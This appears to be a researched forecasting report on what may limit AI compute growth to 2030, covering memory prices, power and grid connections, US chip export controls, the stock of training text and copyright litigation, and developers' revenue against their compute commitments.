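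The manufacturers have a lot to gain from talk of scarcity. SK hynix made an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter of 2026, and its shares rose almost 11% after it reported its results, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). It told investors that its memory was "effectively sold out" through 2029, but it was counting volumes still under negotiation, and signed long-term agreements covered just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Still, the manufacturers know their order books and construction schedules better than anyone else.

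TrendForce has less to gain, but its record on the size of price changes is poor. In November 2025 it correctly predicted that DRAM prices would rise in 2026, but it put the average increase at 58% and the industry's revenue at $301 billion. Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти* reports TrendForce's later count of over $192 billion in revenue for the third quarter alone. The same figures imply about $155 billion for the second quarter, so the two quarters together exceeded the forecast for the whole year.

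The forecasts conflict less than they seem to. As Digitec points out, TrendForce forecasts prices for ordinary DRAM, while the manufacturers' forecasts cover all memory, including HBM. Prices can also stop rising while memory is still scarce. But falling prices from early 2028 are hard to reconcile with Micron's forecast of a much tighter 2028. TrendForce's forecast is easier to check, since anyone can look up contract prices for the first quarter of 2028. SK hynix's forecast can't be checked this way, because whether there is a "shortage" depends on the price used to measure demand.

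Past shortages suggest that memory prices will eventually fall. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School expects new factories to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and warns that memory booms have always ended once new supply arrived. The same happened with polysilicon, the raw material for solar panels, after its shortage in the 2000s. These precedents support TrendForce's forecast of a fall more than the date it gives, since the present boom has already exceeded one of the firm's forecasts.

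Memory prices could fall just as compute growth slows. TrendForce's base case assumes that server shipments will grow more slowly in 2028 because of limited power, more cautious American policy on data centres, and less financing from Nvidia for smaller cloud companies. Forecasters should therefore track server shipments along with prices. Falling prices mean that supply has improved if shipment growth is speeding up, but that demand has weakened if it is slowing.

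The first sign of a change is a slowdown in memory price increases, though it is hard to interpret. TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *AI Server Growth Demand Supports Q4 Memory Contract Price Uptrend*. The DDR5 chip from Team Group's call had been rising by almost 60% a quarter on average. But Megaobzor reports that long-term contracts now cap the price of nearly half the memory customers buy, which may partly explain the slowdown.

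### How Epoch AI's 2024 study has held up

In August 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, which would allow a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations. It concluded that this was probably feasible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chips. It also examined the supply of data and the minimum time each training step takes.

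The study was right about chips, but too cautious. It estimated that such a run would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures computing power relative to one H100 chip. If one developer could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total would have to be about 100 million. The world already had over 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 100 million in early 2028, about two years before the run would need it.

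Its section on memory holds up best. It identified HBM as a constraint when most attention was on processors, and it noted that much of the growth in HBM came from converting capacity for ordinary DRAM. It cited expected HBM growth rates of 45% and 60% a year. TrendForce's figures of 88% for 2025 and a forecast 38% for 2026 work out to about 61% a year. The study did not estimate how the conversion would affect memory prices, through which the shortage reached other memory buyers.

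The packaging forecast is harder to grade. TSMC planned to expand its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and the study projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. AI chip sales since then suggest that packaging did expand quickly, but the sales figures reflect better chips as well as more of them. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's AI chips than in the second, while the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled.

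The study projected data centres of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. Epoch AI put the largest known one at about 1.1 gigawatts in July 2026, so the low end of the range arrived about four years early. The study projected that the capacity of AI data centres in North America would grow from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 30 in 2030, which implies about 8 gigawatts in mid-2026. By then, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The two figures cover different regions, but the projected growth was probably too slow, and the study had described its estimate as conservative.

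It is too early to judge the study's main conclusion. The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, and the study's target is 400 times larger. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from July 2026, it would reach the target in spring 2030. It is also too early to say whether power will stop growth before chips do. Memory became scarce first, but the shortage has raised costs without visibly slowing the growth of compute.

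### Power and the queue for the grid

Developers can afford the electricity. The study estimated that powering AI chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030, and that companies could build gas and solar plants in under two years. Connecting them to the grid takes longer. New transformers can take up to two years to arrive, and power projects in the United States had recently spent an average of five years in the queue to connect. A transmission line takes about ten years to build, twice as long as a new chip factory.

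The computing power of the largest data centres almost certainly can't keep growing at its current rate until mid-2030. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Four more years at that rate would multiply it by about 116. If chips kept becoming 28% more energy-efficient each year, as they did between 2010 and 2024, the record site of mid-2030 would need about 43 times as much power as today's, or 47 gigawatts. That is slightly more than the study's upper limit for a network of data centres spread across the whole United States.

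PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reported an earlier Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts of power in June 2030. Even that is more than any existing industrial site uses. Total training compute could keep growing after growth at single sites falls below trend, because developers can spread a training run over several sites. Google reportedly did this for its Gemini Ultra model, and the study found that network connections would probably not be the limiting factor.

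The total capacity in a grid queue overstates future demand, which limits its use as a signpost even though queues are often public. A developer planning one data centre may apply in three places and build wherever it gets a connection first. Others may apply without having customers or finance. Finished data centres also draw less than their rated capacity. Dominion, the largest electricity provider in Northern Virginia's data centre hub, reported that they draw 60% on average, while experts told Epoch AI that the figure is 40% to 50%. If every developer applied three times for each site it built, 90 gigawatts of applications would become 30 gigawatts of data centres, which at 60% would draw 18 gigawatts on average. AI data centres may draw a higher share of their rated capacity than that.

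Waiting times and steps that cost money, such as paying deposits, ordering transformers and starting construction, are more informative than the size of the grid connection queue. Some developers avoid the queue by buying power directly from a plant next door, which makes them depend less on grid construction and more on regulators. Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but two utilities tried to limit the deal to 300, arguing that it avoided the shared costs of the grid.

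### Export controls

Governments can change the supply of compute far faster than anyone can build a factory. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence, and its rules can take effect on the day it publishes them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on publication in January. BIS had previously presumed that it would deny licences to export certain chips to China and Macau, but it now reviews those applications case by case. The text in the Federal Register (2026) requires exporters to certify, among other things, that the United States has enough of the chip and that production for China won't divert factory capacity from American customers.

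BIS can suspend a rule within weeks of publishing it. On 30 September 2025 it published a rule that extended existing restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. It suspended the changes from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule on remote access, in which a company rents computing power from chips in another country instead of importing them. The rule took effect three days later. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit also applies to companies from Macau and the other countries in the same restricted group. Chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation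 if the data centre later provides that much computing power to such a company.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the rule's limit equals about 750 H100s. In two months, that many chips could perform roughly 10^24 operations, about a five-hundredth of the number used in the largest known training run. The rule therefore affects any serious attempt by a Chinese company to train a frontier model on rented chips abroad. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

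The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for certain American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the Commerce Department announced it would.

Lawyers had been waiting for a rule on this subject, so a forecaster could have expected one, though probably not its date or details. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that its regulations didn't cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill that would have extended its authority to remote access. A forecaster who watched only that bill would have missed the change. BIS said the rule was written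 by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

Controls affect who gets compute more than how much there is. When Chinese cloud companies cut their orders for server memory in late 2026, North American companies took most of the memory they gave up, according to TrendForce. A new control could therefore considerably change a forecast of the gap between American and Chinese developers, but may hardly change a forecast of the world's total compute.

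Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington made or announced at least eight major changes to its chip controls, about one every three months. The AI Diffusion Rule, the licence requirement for Nvidia's H20, the September 2025 rule and the remote access rule tightened the controls. The other four changes loosened them, and two of those reversed a decision less than four months old. The direction of the next change is difficult to predict from this record, and a year-ahead forecast for Chinese developers should allow for several more changes in either direction.

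## Training data and access to it

Language models learn mostly from text that people have written, and forecasters warned years ahead that developers would run out of it. *Chinchilla's wild implications*, an essay from July 2022, argued that a shortage of data would soon limit the models. In *Will we run out of data?*, published that November, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) expected the largest training runs to use up the stock of high-quality text by about 2024. In a 2024 revision, they moved the date to 2028.

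### How much text there is

The revised calculation counts text in tokens, the pieces into which software divides text for a model. One token is about 0.8 English words. In simplified form, the calculation has five steps:

1. The part of the web that search engines index holds about 510 trillion tokens.
2. Between 10% and 40% of this text is good enough to train on.
3. Developers can train on the same text several times, which makes it worth up to five times as much.
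4. Together, these ranges give an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. For example, keeping 20% of the text and counting it three times gives 306 trillion.
5. The largest datasets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in ln(300/10)/ln(2.4) ≈ 3.9 years, or around the start of 2028.

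Villalobos and colleagues also made a projection from training compute. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). For a fixed amount of compute, developers get the best performance with about 20 tokens per parameter. If *C* is training compute and *D* is the number of tokens, these two facts give

*D* = √(20*C*/6)

A run of 5 × 10^28 operations would therefore use about 400 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues gave the two projections equal weight and arrived at a median of 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

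Developers often train smaller models on more text than this formula implies, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With five times as many tokens per parameter, training with the same compute uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates that this would bring the date forward to 2027. With 100 times as many tokens per parameter, the date would have been 2025.

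### Why the date moved by four years

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that only about nine trillion words of high-quality text existed. They started from the supply of books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed that these made up 30% to 50% of a good dataset. The supply of books and papers therefore limited how much web text they counted.

The estimate thus depended on developers continuing to mix text in the same way. In 2023, other researchers showed that models trained on carefully filtered web text could outperform those trained on curated collections. According to Epoch AI, counting this text made the stock five times larger, and allowing for repeated training on the same text multiplied it by another two to five.

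The combined correction, a factor of 10 to 25, moved the date by only a few years because demand was growing exponentially. At 2.4-fold growth a year, a stock *m* times larger lasts ln(*m*)/ln(2.4) years longer, which is 2.6 years for a factor of 10 and 3.7 years for a factor of 25. Villalobos and colleagues found that adding private messages and closed social media would delay the date by only about a year and a half, even if developers could use all of that data. The growth rate of datasets matters more. If datasets grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, 300 trillion tokens would last 8.4 years instead of 3.9.

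The 2022 forecast was roughly right about demand. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. That exceeded the central estimate of all existing high-quality text, but not the upper estimate of 17 trillion words.

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) describes its own assumptions as unrealistic because they rule out major gains in data efficiency. The date it gives for running out of data is therefore a conditional calculation rather than a prediction. A poll of team members gave only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

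### Whether developers may use it

Not all text that exists is available for training. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, which parts of a site to avoid. They can also forbid copying or AI training in their terms of service.

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains used in three public training datasets. It used archived copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service to track how restrictions had changed since 2016. The table gives the share of text on sites that fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler.

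| Text | In 2023 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The full datasets | About 1% | 5% to 7% |
| The largest and best-maintained domains | Under 3% | 20% to 33% |
| News sites among those domains | 3% | Nearly 45% |

Website restrictions on AI training began to rise in mid-2023, just after OpenAI and Google introduced separately named AI crawlers, which site owners could block without disappearing from search results. Terms of service restricted even more text, between 45% and 55% of the full datasets.

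No single developer lost access to this much text. Among the largest domains in one dataset, site owners blocked OpenAI's crawlers from 26% of the text, Anthropic's from 13% and Meta's from 4%. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many owners don't know every crawler's name. Robots.txt, the file that sets these restrictions, is not legally enforceable by itself, and several developers have been accused of ignoring it.

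Restrictions on crawling have only a small effect on the date when text runs out. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, losing 7% of the stock brings the date forward by one month, losing 33% by about five and a half months, and losing 55% by 11 months. Restrictions probably do more harm to the quality of the text, because news sites and forums account for most of them. They also affect new text more than old, since blocking a crawler doesn't delete the copies it has already made.

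Longpre and colleagues forecast that site owners would fully restrict another 7% to 11% of the text on the largest domains by April 2025. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that lets site owners charge crawlers for each visit. This blocking is harder to ignore than a robots.txt file because Cloudflare can refuse to send a crawler the page.

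### Courts and licences

American courts have so far objected more to how AI developers obtained text than to training on it. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. But he found the company infringed authors' rights by keeping more than seven million pirated books in a central library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) reports that the settlement received final approval in July 2026. It pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026).

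That same June, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use in a case against Meta. But he warned that AI output could dilute the market for authors' work, and that better evidence of this might defeat a fair use defence (The Legal 500, *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling*, 2026).

In September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on AI training. It held that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defence for training a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions, and it counted harm to a developing market for training licences against ROSS. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the ruling doesn't settle the cases about language models.

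Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) notes that Alsup and Chhabria had both refused to count the market for training licences. Chhabria reasoned that counting it is circular, because a copyright owner loses licence fees only if the developer needed a licence. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, each new licence could strengthen the case against developers who don't pay. Some developers already have licences. Amazon, for example, agreed in 2025 to pay The New York Times a reported $20 million to $25 million a year.

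The most important case is probably the one against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, which combines 12 lawsuits. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and were awaiting a ruling in early November. The US government has supported OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use. At $3,000 per work, 10.8 million works would cost about $32 billion. News articles are probably worth far less than books, and even $32 billion is about 3% of the industry's yearly capital spending. An order to stop using the text or to destroy datasets could do more harm than the payment.

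A complete victory for OpenAI could also reduce the supply of text. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) argues that publishers would restrict access to more of their work if courts let developers ignore licences. If courts instead required permission for all training, only the richest companies could afford the text.

In Europe, a website's opt-out may have legal force. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, gave his opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports his view that an exception in EU law permits training on copyrighted text. *AI And Copyright* (Snellman, 2026) adds that the developer must have lawful access and the copyright owner must not have reserved the right. The opinion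 isn't binding, and Szpunar advised the court not to rule on training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

Access to training text can change much faster than the amount of text that exists. A forecaster can list the pending court cases and estimate how much text each one could make unavailable, but can't predict the rulings with confidence.

### Whether training has reached the limit

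The largest known training run used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The formula above gives about 41 trillion tokens as the best amount of text for a run of that size, a tenth of the 400 trillion that a run of 5 × 10^28 operations would use. If the largest run keeps growing fivefold a year from July 2026, it will reach 5 × 10^28 operations in spring 2029. If developers use five times as many tokens per parameter, Villalobos and colleagues put the limit at about 6 × 10^27 operations, which the largest run would reach in early 2028.

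Training datasets were still growing at about their earlier rate in 2025. That April, Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, 2.4 times as many as Meta had used for Llama 3 a year earlier. But some of that text was synthetic, meaning models had written it, and many leading developers don't publish the size of their datasets.

Progress wouldn't stop at once if the text ran out. Developers could keep making models larger while training them on the same text. Epoch AI estimates that this could deliver gains equivalent to increasing compute about 100-fold before levelling off. If compute grew fivefold a year, that would take almost three years, though the larger models would cost more to run.

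Developers can also train on the same text more times than they do now. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with only 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. With ordinary settings, extra passes and larger models eventually made the results worse because the models memorised the text. The researchers then penalised large parameter values about 30 times more strongly than usual and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated by extrapolation that the ordinary recipe would need about five times as much text to match the result. A fivefold gain would delay the date when developers run out of text by almost two years if it held at full scale, but a stock of 300 trillion tokens is over a million times larger than the one they tested.

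Synthetic text seems to work best as a supplement to human text. Villalobos and colleagues noted in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on model output can become more uniform and less realistic. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang and colleagues trained over a thousand language models to compare mixtures. Web text rephrased by a model was no better than the original when used alone. The best mixtures were mostly human text. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased and two-thirds original text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on original text alone.

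Reinforcement learning reduces the need for text more directly, at least where a program can check the answers. The model learns from its own successful attempts, so nobody has to write out the solutions. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised a model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 15.6% to 71.0%. The method became central to reasoning models, and developers now use part of their training compute for it. This should delay the date further, since the projections assume that all training compute is used on text.

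Reinforcement learning may still depend heavily on the text models are trained on beforehand. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that, given many attempts at each problem, the original models solved more problems than versions further trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the extra training mostly made models better at finding answers they could already reach. In the same year, researchers at Nvidia found that longer training could produce solutions the original model never found, so it remains unclear whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new.

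### Scarce tasks and expert feedback

The strongest current case that data limits progress concerns tasks and expert judgment rather than web text. Unlike mathematics and programming, most professional work doesn't have many problems with checkable answers, and someone has to build each task and a way to score it. Automating this step looks difficult, since METR got no useful evaluations from models, and evaluations resemble training tasks in many ways.

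Mechanize, a startup that builds such tasks, made the argument in a 2025 essay, *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. By its rough estimate, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of nonstop work at five minutes each. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 11,000 years to write at 40 words a minute. If the comparison is fair, reinforcement learning has used very little human work so far, and developers would need far more tasks to get comparably broad skills from it. Mechanize has a financial interest in this conclusion, but its argument is still worth taking seriously. One of its leaders, Tamay Besiroglu, also co-wrote the 2022 forecast.

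Paying people to write ordinary text would be a very expensive way to relieve a shortage of training data. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people writing full-time would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Expert feedback requires far fewer words, but people qualified to give it are much rarer. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on reinforcement learning environments.

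Researchers also disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that most progress in algorithms has the same effect as more data, which suggests that better algorithms can make up for a shortage of data. They also cite opposing papers, including one in which Beren Millidge argues that much of the progress people credit to algorithms really came from better data. If Millidge is right, a forecast that assumes steady gains from algorithms also assumes a steady supply of better data.

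### Failed, averted or late

The 2022 date was wrong because it assumed too narrow a range of text was useful. The 2028 date can't be scored yet. Based on compute trends, the crossing should fall between early 2028 and spring 2029, so it may come slightly late but well within the forecasters' interval. Developers will probably avoid a slowdown from a shortage of text, at least in subjects with checkable answers, because they already have partial substitutes. The evidence for other work is much weaker.

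Three numbers from each large training run would help distinguish the explanations: the amount of distinct human text, the number of passes over it, and the share of synthetic text. If developers keep adding new human text well past the estimated stock without losing quality, the forecast of exhaustion was wrong. If human text stops growing while passes and synthetic text increase, the text has run out. In that case, if the same growth in compute still improves models at the old rate, developers have averted the slowdown. If the gains start to shrink, the slowdown has only come late.

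To attribute smaller gains to a shortage of data, a forecaster would have to rule out other causes, such as weaker algorithms. One way to check is to compare progress across subjects. A data shortage should slow progress first in subjects where text is rare and answers are hard to check, while weaker algorithms should slow it more evenly.

Data prices could give an earlier sign of scarcity. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that leading developers spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Known payments for data are still small next to the industry's spending on chips and data centres. Better figures on the text itself may take a long time to appear. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but under the official template they need only give broad size ranges.

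## Demand, finance and competition from open models

A few developers pay for most frontier training. They sell access to their best models through subscriptions and per-token fees, and they charge far more than it costs to use an open-weight model. Their sales don't yet cover what they have agreed to spend on computing, so investors pay for much of the capacity before customers use it.

This arrangement depends on paid use continuing to grow, prices holding, and the best models staying far enough ahead of open-weight ones that customers keep paying extra. Investors have to expect all of this to continue, because they commit their money years before they can check whether they were right.

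Developers' spending contracts show how much growth they are counting on. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports that Anthropic has committed to about $900.9 billion of spending, of which it expects to incur $451.6 billion, or about $106 billion a year, by the end of 2030. Cost figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) imply that Anthropic spent about 56% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. If that share stays the same, covering the commitments will take average revenue of about $190 billion a year, or 2.3 times the annual rate Anthropic reported for October.

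Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, puts OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. Spread over four years, that is almost four times its annualised revenue of $50 billion.

Developers can't easily cut this spending if sales disappoint. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes reporting that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion "regardless of actual usage". Suppliers also finance their own customers. The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* lists Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Micron and TSMC among the companies buying $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale. If Anthropic's sales fall, these companies could therefore lose both orders and money on their Anthropic shares.

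### The solvency corridor

Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN, uses scenarios to analyze how fast demand has to grow. His paper, *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), describes a "solvency corridor", the combinations of demand growth and efficiency gains at which new capacity earns back its cost. He concludes that the number of tokens customers use must roughly double each year for four years.

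The analysis covers chips that run models, not chips that train them. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and working data from memory, so output depends mainly on memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read. Matsuoka's parameters reproduce his thresholds in three steps:

1. Announced plans increase total bandwidth by 45% in 2027, 40% in 2028 and 30% in 2029, or 2.64-fold in all.
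2. Owners need to keep about 90% of it busy. Starting from full use in 2026, demand for bandwidth must therefore grow 2.38-fold in three years, or 1.33-fold a year.
3. If the data read per token falls by a share *e* each year, token use must grow by a factor of 1.33/(1 − *e*).

| Yearly fall in data read per token | Token growth needed per year |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.6-fold |
| 30% (Matsuoka's central case) | 1.9-fold |
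| 45% | 2.4-fold |

Faster efficiency gains raise the threshold because the same chips can serve more tokens. A 30% fall in the data read per token lets a data centre serve 43% more tokens, and if customers don't want the extra tokens, some chips stand idle. Matsuoka sees a fair chance that efficiency gains will slow, because one of the main techniques, compressing a model's working data, is already close to its theoretical limit.

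The thresholds are just as sensitive to the growth of capacity, which Matsuoka doesn't vary in this test. He uses a growth rate of 30% to 45% a year for installed bandwidth, far below the 2.5-fold yearly growth in the computing power of newly sold chips. Bandwidth usually improves more slowly than computing power, so the two rates can differ. But if total bandwidth doubled every year, token use would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year in the central case.

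Matsuoka also treats demand growth and efficiency as separate inputs, though efficiency can create demand. If developers pass on every saving, and a 1% price cut makes customers use more than 1% more tokens, efficiency gains would increase the demand for bandwidth. This is the Jevons paradox, named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

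### Prices and older chips

A data centre can lose money even when its chips are busy if it mostly sells cheap tokens. Matsuoka considers two pricing scenarios. Under sticky pricing, the price of the best models stays the same regardless of the price of ordinary ones. Under coupled pricing, the price of the best models falls in proportion to that of ordinary ones. He then calculates what share of a data centre's tokens must sell at premium prices for its chips to break even, and considers 10% to 20% plausible.

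Chips bought in 2026, when memory was expensive, need 31% even if premium prices hold. Those bought in 2027 need only 8% to 11% in every case. Those bought in 2028 and 2029 need 10% to 17% under sticky pricing, but 21% to 38% if prices are coupled and memory stays expensive.

New chips also compete with old ones whose owners have already written off the purchase price. Matsuoka estimates that moving a given amount of data costs 3.2 times as much on a new chip in 2026 as on a paid-off H100. Owners of older chips can therefore charge prices that cover their own running costs but are too low to cover a newcomer's costs.

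So far, prices for premium models seem to have held up better than their volume. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many competing models, Anthropic earned about 42% of the revenue from 11% of the tokens in late May 2026. That is about six times as much per token as the other providers averaged. But between January and June, models costing less than $1 per million input tokens went from receiving 18% of requests to 41%.

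A shift to open models would hurt model developers more than cloud companies. Matsuoka notes that large cloud companies earn operating margins above 33% on open-weight models, which they can offer without having paid to train them. Data centres could therefore stay full while the income that pays for frontier training shrinks. If demand for all models fell instead, chip owners would take losses, but their chips could still be rented, probably at lower prices. Most of the damage to AI progress would come later, because companies would have ordered fewer new factories and data centres.

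### Five scenarios

Matsuoka gives probabilities for five outcomes by 2030:

| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating Landlord Oligopoly | 25% | Demand stays near the threshold, and owners of older chips set prices and rent to developers |
| Commoditization Crash | 25% | Token use grows less than 1.7-fold a year or premium prices collapse, and recent buyers of chips take heavy losses |
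| Jevons Absorption | 20% | Token use grows at least 2.5-fold a year and fills all the new capacity |
| System-Layer Re-differentiation | 18% | Open models do routine work, and customers pay premium prices only for the hardest tasks |
| Geopolitical Bifurcation | 12% | Export controls on models split the market between Western and Chinese suppliers |

Matsuoka derives the corridor from a model but sets these probabilities by judgement. He raised the probability of a crash from 15% to 30% over several drafts, then lowered it to 25% after reviewers objected that he had only weeks of evidence. In the latest revision, he explains why the crash and bifurcation have become more likely but leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The scenarios overlap, since he thinks export controls could also occur in the oligopoly, re-differentiation and crash scenarios.

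Matsuoka discloses that he developed the models and drafts with Anthropic's Claude, and that OpenAI's ChatGPT provided review comments, including on the probabilities. Both companies have a stake in his conclusions. The probabilities are best read as one informed person's opinion, but other people can check and rerun the thresholds.

### Forecasts from before the suspected break

Matsuoka suspects that demand changed in the second quarter of 2026. Until then, companies had encouraged staff to use AI freely, and software agents reread long documents at every step. Then some companies spent their annual AI budgets within months and began to limit use, shorten prompts and send routine work to cheaper models. In a June survey by the bank UBS, about 60% of companies said they were restraining AI spending.

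If so, forecasts made before the change extrapolate from a regime that may have ended. Goldman Sachs, for example, projected in May 2026 that token use would grow 24-fold by 2030. That is 2.2-fold a year, only slightly above the threshold in Matsuoka's central case. He advises treating such projections as upper limits, along with his own estimate that underlying demand was growing two- to threefold a year. He reached that estimate by discounting public counts, which showed four- to sevenfold growth but included tokens nobody had chosen to buy, such as AI summaries in search results.

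Treating old forecasts as upper limits is right only if the break was downward, and recent forecasts of AI revenue have been much too low. In December 2025, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that Anthropic expected annualised revenue of around $26 billion in 2026. Its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026. Matsuoka himself called the break unconfirmed and asked for two quarters of data before anyone relied on it.

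By early December, one of those quarters was complete. The revenue of the two largest independent developers looked like this:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 (probably unaudited) | About $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 (probably unaudited) | About $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Annualised, end of September (unaudited) | About $50 billion | About $71 billion |
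| Latest annualised figure (unaudited) | $50 billion, end of November | $81 billion, end of October |

OpenAI's figure for 2025 comes from audited accounts that leaked to the press, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. The accounts also show an operating loss of $20.9 billion. OpenAI's third-quarter figure comes from a Bloomberg report relayed by 杨 (2026) in *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标*. The second-quarter figure is derived from the growth of nearly 50% given in the same report. Anthropic disclosed its quarterly revenue in an amendment to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. Such filings normally contain audited annual accounts and unaudited quarterly ones.

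Annualised revenue is an informal measure that each company calculates differently. Anthropic scales up its usage fees from the latest 28 days and its subscription fees from one month to a full year. OpenAI also combines subscriptions with a projection of recent use. In September, investors believed OpenAI's figure was $70 billion, then learned that it was close to $50 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that they had added the 70% growth OpenAI reported to an August figure of $40 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that a source gave CNBC a different explanation, in which the higher number included all revenue from sales through partners to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic.

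Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* reports that Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from over 140% to around 45% in the third quarter. At that rate, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year, so the slowdown was nowhere near a crash. Anthropic also seems to have had more demand than it planned for. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss, which followed an operating profit of $974 million, to computing capacity that Anthropic bought at short notice.

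The fourth quarter looks weaker, at least at OpenAI. Its annualised revenue didn't grow in October or November and ended up nearly 20% below its internal outlook, while Anthropic's grew 14% in October. Over the two months, the companies' combined annualised revenue grew at a rate of 1.6-fold a year if Anthropic's didn't grow in November, or 2.7-fold if Anthropic repeated its October growth.

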